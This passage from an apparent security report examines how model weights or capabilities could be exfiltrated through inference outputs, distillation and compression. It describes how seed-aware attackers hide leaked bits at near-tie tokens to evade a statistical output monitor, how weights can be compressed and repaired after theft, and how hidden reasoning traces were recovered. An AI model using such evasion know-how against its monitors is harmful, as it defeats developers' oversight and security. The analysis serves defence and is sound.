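Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A reply with such a mismatch multiplies the money by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If the server is honest and the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. If an attack causes such mismatches in half the replies, the money grows by about 66% per reply and passes 200 after about 11 replies.

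If the server is honest, the gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 units, no matter how long the game lasts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise the alarm when the gambler reaches 200 units. They allow another 0.5% for the risk that their estimate of q is too low, which puts the chance of any false alarm at 1% or less. They run seven such bets with different thresholds and average them, so they don't have to guess in advance how wide a gap to look for.

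### Results of the October 2026 test

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test on four models. For each, they calibrated it on 250 honest replies and drew 1,000 streams of 250 replies from a separate set. They simulated two kinds of attacker. A seed-blind attacker doesn't know the noise, so many of its mismatches fall where the leading tokens are far apart. A seed-aware attacker knows the noise and deviates only at near-ties, where honest mismatches are common.

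| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Seed-blind attack: bits per token | Median replies before alarm | Seed-aware attack at its highest rate: bits per token | Streams caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.105 | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.183 | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.120 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.159 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |

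The test caught every seed-blind stream and raised no false alarms. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned the three-class rule into an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It went off on 98.4% to 100% of the honest streams, because the noise on honest servers sometimes favours a low-ranked token, and a rounding difference there counts as dangerous. It missed the seed-blind attack because the attacker always sent tokens near the top of the model's ranking, so the rule classed the mismatches as merely suspicious.

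The comparison is a little unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who deliberately left each developer to decide how to combine flags into an alarm. But it shows that their main result, a 200-fold slowdown, holds only if someone also counts the suspicious tokens and acts when there are too many. They calculated the 0.5% from honest traffic, in which suspicious tokens are rare. A server free to send only suspicious tokens could leak up to 3 bits per token, and the slowdown would be less than sixfold.

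Seed-aware attacks were much harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the test caught every stream at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies, but only 5.6% of streams at 0.010 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none at any of the rates tried. This model and OLMoE-1B-7B have more honest mismatches, including where the gap is wide, which help hide an attack. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, so a tiny rounding difference might send a token through a different part. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to separate the effects of design and software.

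An attack that stays hidden for 250 replies may still be caught if it runs longer. The 250 honest test replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B contain about 70,000 tokens, and an attack of that length would send about 265 bytes at 0.030 bits per token. Sending a terabyte at that rate would take almost a trillion replies. If the attack makes the telltale mismatches even slightly more common than q, the gambler's money will tend to grow, and a long enough stream will set off the alarm.

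An attack that keeps its mismatch rate below q may never trigger the check, and q was high in this experiment because each estimate came from only 125 replies. With that many replies, q is about 5.6% even for a type of mismatch that never occurred. With 12,500, it would be about 0.06%. A developer with plenty of trusted traffic could therefore catch attacks that this experiment missed.

Conditions on a real service may be harder. The experiment handled one request at a time, while a busy server constantly changes how many it processes together, which adds rounding differences. The 1% guarantee also assumes that users keep sending the same mix of prompts as during calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address part of the calibration problem in a companion paper, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, due to appear at a workshop in Sendai, Japan, in December 2026.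 Conformal methods set a threshold by ranking each new score among scores from trusted examples. The paper uses them to keep the false-alarm rate the same whether the next token is easy or hard to predict. It also adds a test for single replies, but that test controls the error rate only if it is run once.

Even the undetected rate of 0.030 bits per token would slow a thief considerably. A one-terabyte theft would take about 570 days on a service that sends out a terabyte a day, but only about eight days on the cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 30 replies on any service. A developer with heavy traffic would still want to cap the total, but the cap could be loose.

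The check also cannot recall a reply that has already been sent. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a developer could either hold replies until they pass, regenerating those that fail, or check them after sending and isolate any server with too many suspicious tokens. Holding replies would delay every customer, while checking them afterwards lets a thief keep any data sent before the server is isolated. Neither option stops a customer from training another model on genuine replies, because those replies pass the check.

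## The case that bits of output are the wrong thing to count

People who hold the third view think the weight file is the wrong thing to measure against. A thief usually wants what the model can do, and training another model on its ordinary answers may reproduce much of that with far fewer bits than the weights contain.

### Copying behaviour without the weights

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs so that the student learns to respond as the teacher would. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Functional extraction means building a model that does the same job as someone else's using only access to its interface, usually by distillation. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, call this capability stealing and note that researchers first studied it on image classifiers.

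A distilled student has its own weights, which may differ from the teacher's in number and arrangement. Recovering weights means obtaining the teacher's actual values, as researchers have done for the last layer of some models using detailed output scores.

The counting rule still holds against a distiller. Replies totaling at most k bits multiply the chance of guessing the exact weights by at most 2^k. By the theorem that Mestel cites, the same factor limits how much the replies improve the chance of producing a good enough imitation. But a distiller's starting chance is much higher. Someone who knows nothing about a one-terabyte file has a 1 in 2^(8 trillion) chance of guessing it, and even a billion bits of replies leave that chance negligible. A distiller needs only one of a huge number of weight files that would behave almost alike, and starts with a model that already writes fluent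 English and working code.

If the distiller's starting chance of producing a good enough imitation is 1 in 2^(1 million), the bound no longer rules out success after a million bits (125 kilobytes) of output. Nobody knows the real starting chance for any frontier model, so a developer cannot use the bound to set an output budget.

The student needs to learn only what its own training left out. A model that can already solve equations might learn from a few thousand examples to check its solutions, and a weaker model can sometimes correct an answer after ten yes-or-no replies from a stronger one.

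### The campaigns against Claude

The best-documented cases are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It reports that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They mainly targeted its skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

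Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns, including one by Alibaba that reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

Anthropic counts exchanges rather than tokens, so the ceilings below assume 1,000 returned tokens per exchange and 17 bits per token. If replies averaged 10,000 tokens, each ceiling would be ten times as high.

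| Company | Period or date of report | Exchanges (at least) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3 GB |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 7 GB |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 28 GB |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 0.9 GB |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 26 GB |
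| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 49 GB |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 321 GB |

The 16 million exchanges in the February report total about 34 gigabytes. Even if all of that data had described the weights, a thief trying to copy an unpredictable one-terabyte file would still have had to guess at least 966 gigabytes. But the servers were working as designed, so the replies probably revealed almost nothing about the exact weights.

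Alibaba's campaign was large enough to matter even for a weight budget, since its ceiling of 321 gigabytes is well above 100 gigabytes, the effective size of a one-terabyte model by RAND's one-tenth rule. But a developer using such a budget would catch the campaign only if it knew that the accounts belonged together. At the peak, each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or 1.8 megabytes, which a busy corporate customer could easily match.

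The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much a distiller gained. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric for reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to repeat the ones that score well. A mark from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, so 150,000 bare marks would fit in about 62 kilobytes. At the other extreme, Anthropic counted 3 million exchanges by Zhipu over ten days in June, and Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

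The counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and the company cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical and describes most distillation as "rather benign", because much of it uses a model to process and refine data the developer already has. Several companies' models could do this work, so a large number of exchanges doesn't by itself prove that a rival has copied something only Claude could do.

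### How close the imitation comes

Researchers can measure how well a student model imitates its teacher by the share of the gap between them that training closes: (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before). A student that rises from 40 to 60 points, when its teacher scores 80, has closed half the gap. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applied this measure to a student with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to summarise and label text. The student closed 92% of the gap in the length of its summaries but only 12% in their faithfulness to the source. Results from such a small model on a narrow task cannot show what a large lab could achieve, but they show that a student can learn a teacher's form much more easily than its accuracy.

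Interconnects expects the benefits of distillation to be similarly uneven at the frontier. In its view, distillation can greatly improve a skill for which a lab has no training process of its own, but helps much less with other skills.

Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation considerably improved a student model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. A student could also become more useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning ability supports nearly every task. This matters for any defence that blocks only dangerous questions, but the September report gives no scores showing how large the effect is.

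### Withholding the reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces are valuable training material because they contain the steps as well as the result, so developers now usually hide them and show customers a short summary.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well this protects a model. Their main teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which returns an answer and a summary. They trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning to fit each question, summary and answer, whether or not it matched what GPT-5.4 mini had done, and then trained students on the result. They built the separate model using traces from an open model, either the strong DeepSeek-R1 or a much weaker relative of it. The table gives one student's percentage scores (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on tests of mathematics (MATH500), mixed science and mathematics (JEEBench) and programming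 (LiveCodeBench).

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with invented reasoning (weak open model) | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
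| GPT-5.4 mini's answers with invented reasoning (DeepSeek-R1) | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |

Hiding the traces protected against simple imitation, since training on the answers alone made the student worse on all three tests. Adding invented reasoning undid much of that protection in mathematics and science, but not in programming. The last two rows weaken the case that the student owed its gains to GPT-5.4 mini, because training on free traces from DeepSeek-R1 worked just as well on JEEBench and better on LiveCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues explain that DeepSeek-R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect their method to help most when the teacher is much stronger than any open model.

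Another version of the experiment used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, because its real traces are public. On JEEBench, the same student scored 21.6% after training on answers alone, 36.3% with summaries and reasoning invented with the weak model's help, and 43.7% with the real traces. The invented reasoning therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the real traces gave.

The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost about $173. At the listed price, $173 buys at most 38.5 million output tokens, including hidden ones, so the replies totaled less than 90 megabytes. A cap of 274 megabytes a day, tight enough to protect a two-terabyte model for two years, would allow that much output within eight hours.

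A developer can also show the reasoning but make it less useful for training a student model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests a defence that rewrites each trace before release. Two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, performed worse after training on the rewritten traces than on the originals. Just telling the teacher model to use obscure technical language had little effect, and student accuracy stayed within 3% of the level reached with ordinary traces. A rewritten trace may have as many bits as the original and still be less useful for training, so a bit count would not reflect the benefit of this defence.

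*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had returned to customers in encrypted form. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) described early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as putting the fall in extracted reasoning tokens at "10 to 100 times". These figures do not measure how much worse the distillers' models became.

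Distillers can also switch to another company's model. According to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, Chinese developers turned to Google's latest models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. A single company can therefore protect its own model without doing much to slow its rivals.

### What a thief gains from the weights themselves

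Defenders of weight budgets can accept all of this and still argue that stolen weights are worth more than a distilled model. A distiller has to collect the replies, obtain a capable student model and pay to train it, and the result is usually less capable than the teacher. Anthropic notes that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. Someone who steals the weights gets an exact copy of the model.

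Stolen weights also come without the protections around the interface. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model either, but they can prevent some skills from being distilled through the interface. Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models whose safeguards it judged weaker. A thief with Fable's weights could run the model without the filters that screen its traffic and train it to stop refusing.

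Distillation works only on models that the distiller can query. By September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. An intruder inside the company might steal the weights of a model that no customer has ever used, and for such a model the weights are the main thing to protect.

For a public model the balance is less clear. A stolen weight file loses value as better models appear, whereas a distiller can move to each new release, as MiniMax did within a day. The defences also have little in common. Hiding the model's reasoning and checking customers' identities do not stop an intruder from copying the weight file, and a cap based on the size of that file allows more than enough output for distillation.

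### Evidence on which threat matters more

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of the same student model with equal computing power, some on the developer's own data and others on increasing numbers of replies from a stronger teacher model. They would then measure how much of the gap to the teacher each copy closed, including on subjects the replies never covered. If the students nearly matched the teacher after a few gigabytes of replies, a weight budget would protect little that a rival could not get by querying the model. If their progress levelled off well below the teacher, stolen weights would keep much of their extra value over the replies.

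The available results cover only the start of such a curve. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000, their student model's score rose from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH500 and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. Most of the JEEBench gain came in the first 5,000 extra queries. The campaigns against Claude involved up to 10,000 times as many exchanges, and nobody has published a controlled result at that scale.

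The October defences are a flawed natural experiment in how heavily the distillers depended on Claude. Heavy dependence should make their next models worse, but the move to Gemini and other changes also affect those models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly has a significant influence and is comparatively fixable. Checking whether its influence is significant would require estimating how much each of the other sources contributed over the same months.

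If a rival suddenly matched a model that no outsider had been able to query, that would be some evidence that weight theft matters. It would rule out distillation from that model, but investigators would still have to consider stolen research and the rival's own progress as well as stolen weights.

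## How few bits make a usable stolen copy

A thief can compress the weights before sending them out, so the smallest useful copy can be much smaller than the file on the developer's servers. A safe output budget has to be smaller than that copy.

Researchers measure this compression in bits per parameter, which is the size of the file in bits divided by the number of weights. Most models start at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. At 4 bits it takes up 500 gigabytes, and at 1 bit it takes up 125 gigabytes. A file can use less than 1 bit per parameter if it describes weights in groups. For example, replacing every group of 16 weights with the closest of 256 stored patterns takes 8 bits per group, or half a bit per weight, plus a little space for the patterns.

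### Damage first, repair later

A thief can compress a model more than a company that wants to serve it cheaply, because the company needs the result to run fast and answer well immediately. The thief can accept a file that is slow to unpack, and a model that barely works at first, since further training can repair much of the damage once the copy is outside. Davis Brown, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed two open models, trained the damaged copies further, and compared them with copies made by AQLM, a compression method meant for ordinary serving. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, and log loss on web text, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

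| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU after repair | Log loss after repair | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% | 3.28 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5% | 3.33 | 50.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9% | 3.69 | 23.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4% | 4.27 | 24.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% | 2.55 | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5% | 2.81 | 65.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2% | 3.16 | 60.3% |
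| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5% | 3.22 | 34.0% |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The repair training took a billion tokens, about one seven-thousandth of the number used in Qwen2's original training. If the same fraction were enough for a model that cost $200 million to train, the repair would cost less than $30,000. The same training applied to random weights left the score at 25.6%, so the ability came from the compressed file.

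The repaired copy compares less favorably with the original on log loss, which rose from 3.28 to 3.69. This means the copy typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. But it was repaired with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of a shorter repair.

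*Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) shows the same pattern of damage and repair. Compressing some layers of Qwen3-4B to 2 bits cut its score on a small mathematics test from 56.3% to 1.5%. The paper reports strong overall recovery after training on only 10,000 samples, but suggests that mathematics may need separate repair. The training used the uncompressed model as a teacher. A thief with only the compressed copy would not have that model, but could still collect its replies through the public interface, and distillation from those replies could help repair the stolen weights.

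### The claim of 0.1 bits

Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B could shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold compression. When they rebuilt the weights from the compressed file, the average squared difference from the originals stayed very low. They did not produce a working 70B model of that size, and limited resources kept them from running full evaluations on the Llama 3 models.

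A low error in the weights is weak evidence that the model works. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and compression replaces them all with zeros, the mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the model is destroyed. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that very small copies work. If weights were independent and normally distributed, the best possible code with R bits per weight would leave a mean squared error of 2^(−2R) times their variance, which is about 6% of the variance at 2 bits and 87% at 0.1 bits. Real weights have some structure that a code can exploit, but at 0.1 bits per weight, a code would need a great deal of structure to reach a low error.

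Samsung researchers have built and tested models compressed to 0.1 bits per weight. *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports their perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Compression raised the perplexity of Llama2-13B from 4.88 to 15.09, and that of QwQ, which has 32 billion parameters, from 6.34 to 35.26. The QwQ result counts against the idea that larger models always compress better. *LittleBit-2* (Lee and Kim) used an improved method to bring Gemma-3 27B to a perplexity of 16.38 at 0.1 bits per weight, with an average of 47% on reasoning tests. These models still run, but they are badly damaged.

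Even the file sizes were larger than 0.1 bits suggests, because that figure covers only the main weight matrices. Llama2-13B as a whole shrank about 31-fold. Both methods also train the compressed model to imitate the original, so a thief would have to do that training on the developer's machines before the theft. But a thief doesn't have to keep the model small after unpacking it, and so might repair it better than these results indicate.

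### Choosing a number for the budget

Models compressed to around 1 bit per parameter are now commercial products. PrismML (2026), an American start-up, released a version of Qwen3.6 27B that takes up 3.9 gigabytes instead of 54, or about 1.1 bits per parameter. The company says this version keeps more than 90% of the original's benchmark performance, with no repair needed. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *BTC-LLM* that LLaMA-2-13B lost 3.1% in accuracy at 0.8 bits.

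Compression at this level doesn't need much computing power either. *NanoQuant* (Chong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced Llama2-70B from 138 gigabytes to 5.35, about 0.6 bits per parameter, in 13 hours on a single GPU.

But most of these results come from short tests, which can hide damage. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that each take an AI agent about 150 tool calls. One 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. Kim's own compressed files did better than that version, solving 46 tasks at 2.5 bits and 33 at 2 bits, compared with the original's 44. MMLU also consists of short questions, so the 1.6 points that Qwen2-1.5B lost may understate how much worse a stolen copy would be at long tasks.

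The table shows how the choice affects a cap that has to protect a trillion-parameter model for two years.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the copy | Cap per day | Test results near this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 2.7 GB | Original model |
| 4 | 500 GB | 685 MB | Little or no loss, even on long programming tasks |
| 2.5 | 313 GB | 428 MB | Level with the original on long programming tasks (27B model) |
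| 1.15 | 144 GB | 197 MB | 1.6 points lost on MMLU after repair (1.5B model) |
| 0.58 | 73 GB | 99 MB | 8.1 points lost on MMLU after repair (1.5B model) |
| 0.1 | 13 GB | 17 MB | Severe damage in models of up to 32B |

RAND advises assuming that a usable stolen copy takes up a tenth of the model's size in memory, which is 1.6 bits per parameter for a model stored at 16 bits. For a model already stored at 4 bits, a tenth is 0.4 bits, so it is safer to set the budget in bits per parameter than as a fraction of the file size.

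Experiments can only lower the estimate of the smallest usable copy, because a failed attempt shows only that one method failed. Methods are also improving quickly. On Llama-3 8B at 0.55 bits per parameter, an earlier method called STBLLM gave a perplexity of about 242, Lee and colleagues reached 18.5, and Lee and Kim reached 14.0, compared with about 6 for the original model. A developer whose model has to stay secret for two years should therefore assume that a usable copy could be smaller than the current record. Half a bit per parameter seems a reasonable planning figure, though nobody has shown that a frontier model would still be worth having at that size.

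A stolen copy is worth little unless it outperforms the open models that anyone can download. How much quality a thief can give up to compression therefore depends on how far ahead of those models the original is, and heavy compression could erase a lead of a few months.

### Compression and the time a theft takes

Brown and colleagues turn the size of the copy into a number of days. They assume a compromised server that hides the stolen data in replies to an accomplice's accounts. The time in days is

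T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. The variable c is easy to misread. The paper calls it the compression ratio, but it is the fraction of the file that remains, so 32-fold compression means c = 1/32. Entering 32 would make the answer 1,024 times too long.

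In the paper's main case, the model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The thieves have 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the bits for hidden data, which gives them 4.8 billion hidden bits a day.

- Without compression, c = 1 and the theft takes 6,000 days.
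- With c = 1/32, or half a bit per parameter, it takes 187.5 days.

They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability 0.999^T. That is about 0.2% for the uncompressed file and 83% for the compressed one. If each account also receives one image a day, the time falls to 118 days for the uncompressed file and under 4 days for the compressed one.

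The model's assumptions about detection favour the thieves. The daily chance of detection stays at 0.1% however many accounts they use or how much they send, and the model leaves out the risk that someone notices the compression running on the server. The value of s also assumes that nobody checks the replies. The 200,000 accounts receive a billion words a day, or about 1.3 billion tokens. If output checks limited the thieves to the 0.086 bits per token that Rinberg and colleagues measured, stealing even the compressed copy would take about 22 years.

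### When only an adapter is secret

Many organisations run an open model with a private adapter on top. A thief can download the base model, so they only need to steal the adapter. Rinberg puts a typical adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million parameters at the lowest rank and 81 million at rank 32. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 5 to 162 megabytes, which roughly matches Rinberg's range.

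Rinberg asked about 20 colleagues in AI safety how much they used models and agents, and estimated that a team like theirs receives about 0.7 gigabytes of output a day. An intruder who could use all of that capacity would need about 20 minutes to send out a 10-megabyte adapter and about seven hours to send out a 200-megabyte one. Rinberg and colleagues expect checking outputs to slow this 200-fold, to about three days for the smaller adapter and two months for the larger. Protecting the smaller adapter for a year would require capping the whole team's output at about 27 kilobytes a day, or nine pages of plain text.

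The useful part of an adapter can be far smaller still. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers (26 bytes) on top of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Across six mathematics tests, training 196 numbers (392 bytes) gave 87% of the improvement from retraining all 7.6 billion weights.

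This worked only with reinforcement learning. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues argue that a model learning from solutions has to absorb many irrelevant details of the text, while the only useful signal in reinforcement learning is whether each answer is right. Their GSM8K training made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, which produced 90,000 right-or-wrong marks. By this argument, the training could not have taught the model more than 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, however large the adapter was.

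An adapter that holds a company's internal documents would need more than 26 bytes, because it has to store their content. Morris and colleagues note that the original training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems, in which case the 13 numbers mostly brought out what the models had already learned. But no practical output budget will protect an adapter that only steers a public model towards something it can nearly do.

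### Keys and ideas

No output cap can protect an encryption key, so a developer has to keep it off machines that an intruder might control. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind better models, are much harder to separate in this way. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a person can explain some of these insights in a few sentences. A cap of 197 megabytes a day, strict enough to protect a trillion-parameter model at 1.15 bits per parameter, still lets out about 66,000 pages of text daily.

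The report finds no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Its example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which is among the most important ideas in the field and could leak through an overheard phone call. A large training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, but people still describe it in conversations, documents and slides.

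Stolen weights are ready to use, whereas a stolen insight, such as a training method, is useful only to a group with enough computing power, data and skilled staff. Such a group could apply it to every model it builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

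Since size offers no protection, the report relies mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that no one person or system has all of it. At the second of its five security levels, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments with access lists, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption. At the fifth, meant to defend against the most capable states, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, and all work on the protected insights stays in approved, isolated locations.

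These rules reduce productivity because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The 20 experts the team consulted agreed that compartments were necessary, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. Their ratings are judgements, and the report has no measurements of how much leakage each level would prevent.

### Countermeasures in the weights themselves

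Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights to make theft harder or less rewarding.

One defense is to make the weights harder to compress. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on another 100 million tokens with a penalty on correlations between the rows of its weight matrices, so that the weights looked more like random numbers. This made the weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress. If the only effect were a larger file, a theft that took 100 days would instead take 103 to 110. The researchers measured the effect by the error in the decompressed weights, so nobody knows whether it would remain after a thief trained the model further to repair the damage from compression.

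Another idea, which Greenblatt also proposed, is to rearrange the weights regularly so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The tested version changes pairs of matrices in the model's attention layers that affect the output only through their product. For example, doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the product the same, and rotations allow many more such changes. But the thief can also compute the product and use it to put each stolen piece into a standard form that doesn't depend on when it was copied.

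When Brown and colleagues put one standardised layer from Qwen2.5-1.5B into a smaller model, a few dozen training steps were enough to make it useful again, but restoring all the layers together was much harder. They also tried adding noise to the weights. This raised the error of the thief's calculation by nearly 50% but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and they expect that a skilled thief could filter the noise out. Rearrangement therefore forces the thief to do more computing, some of it on a server where someone might notice, but it doesn't make the stolen weights less valuable. It also works only if the defender wipes the old weights every time, because a thief who could keep one complete compressed copy inside the building could send it out as slowly as necessary.

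The favoured method is a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records where and when the developer loaded that copy. The mark holds 128 bits, and adding it to one layer takes a tenth of a second. The full record was still readable without errors after the marked model was trained on 1.2 million more tokens.

That is a much gentler test than the theft they describe, in which the thief compresses the weights to about 1 bit each and then trains the copy on a billion tokens, over 800 times as many as in the test. They also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Even if the mark survived, it would not slow the theft. It could help the developer identify the compromised server and take legal action, but only after the developer obtained the stolen weights, which may never happen if the thief keeps them private.

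## How much data honest use has to send out

A developer's safety margin depends on both the size of the smallest usable copy of the weights and the amount of output that customers and researchers need, because any cap on output has to leave room for that use. If honest use sends out D bytes a day, even the tightest workable cap guarantees at most S/D days before a thief has a copy of size S.

### Greenblatt's forecast and today's traffic

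In Redwood Research's 2024 proposal, Greenblatt expected economics to keep this ratio manageable for a lab's best model. Greenblatt argued that a lab planning to run a model on far more tokens than it trained on would do better to spend more on training, so total use should be at most 10 to 100 times the training data, and might be much less. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. Most of the tokens a model handles are prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre, so Greenblatt thought generated tokens and parameters might be similar in number. The argument doesn't apply to cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which developers keep small because they expect to run them so much.

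Greenblatt imagined GPT-6, then two generations away, writing a short book for everyone on Earth. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens each make 800 trillion tokens. Greenblatt put the weights at 100 terabytes, assuming one terabyte for GPT-4 and a tenfold increase with each generation. If compression could reduce the text to 0.1 bits per token, all the books would fit into 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. A second estimate, based on the number of words OpenAI was generating, gave 200 trillion tokens over six months.

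The traffic forecast has proved fairly accurate. Google launched its Gemini 4 Neon model on November 18, 2026, and by December 4 customers had processed 100 trillion tokens through the model's programming interface (API), according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). Such counts normally include prompts as well as output. If a tenth of the tokens were output, Neon would generate about 110 trillion output tokens in six months at that rate, around half of Greenblatt's second estimate.

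The forecast for the size of the weights looks much too high. Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in February 2026, and Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes at 4 or 8 bits per parameter. If Neon is about that size, six months of its text, at two bytes per token, would be 75 to 150 times as large as its weights. Greenblatt's figures for GPT-6 imply a ratio of only 4.

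Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights take up about a terabyte. The traffic estimate is based on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg assumed that up to half of these were output and that OpenAI produced four times as much as OpenRouter. At two bytes per token, those assumptions give 4 terabytes a day, not one. A commenter thought a 10% output share was more plausible, which would give 0.8 terabytes, so the original figure may be about right for that date.

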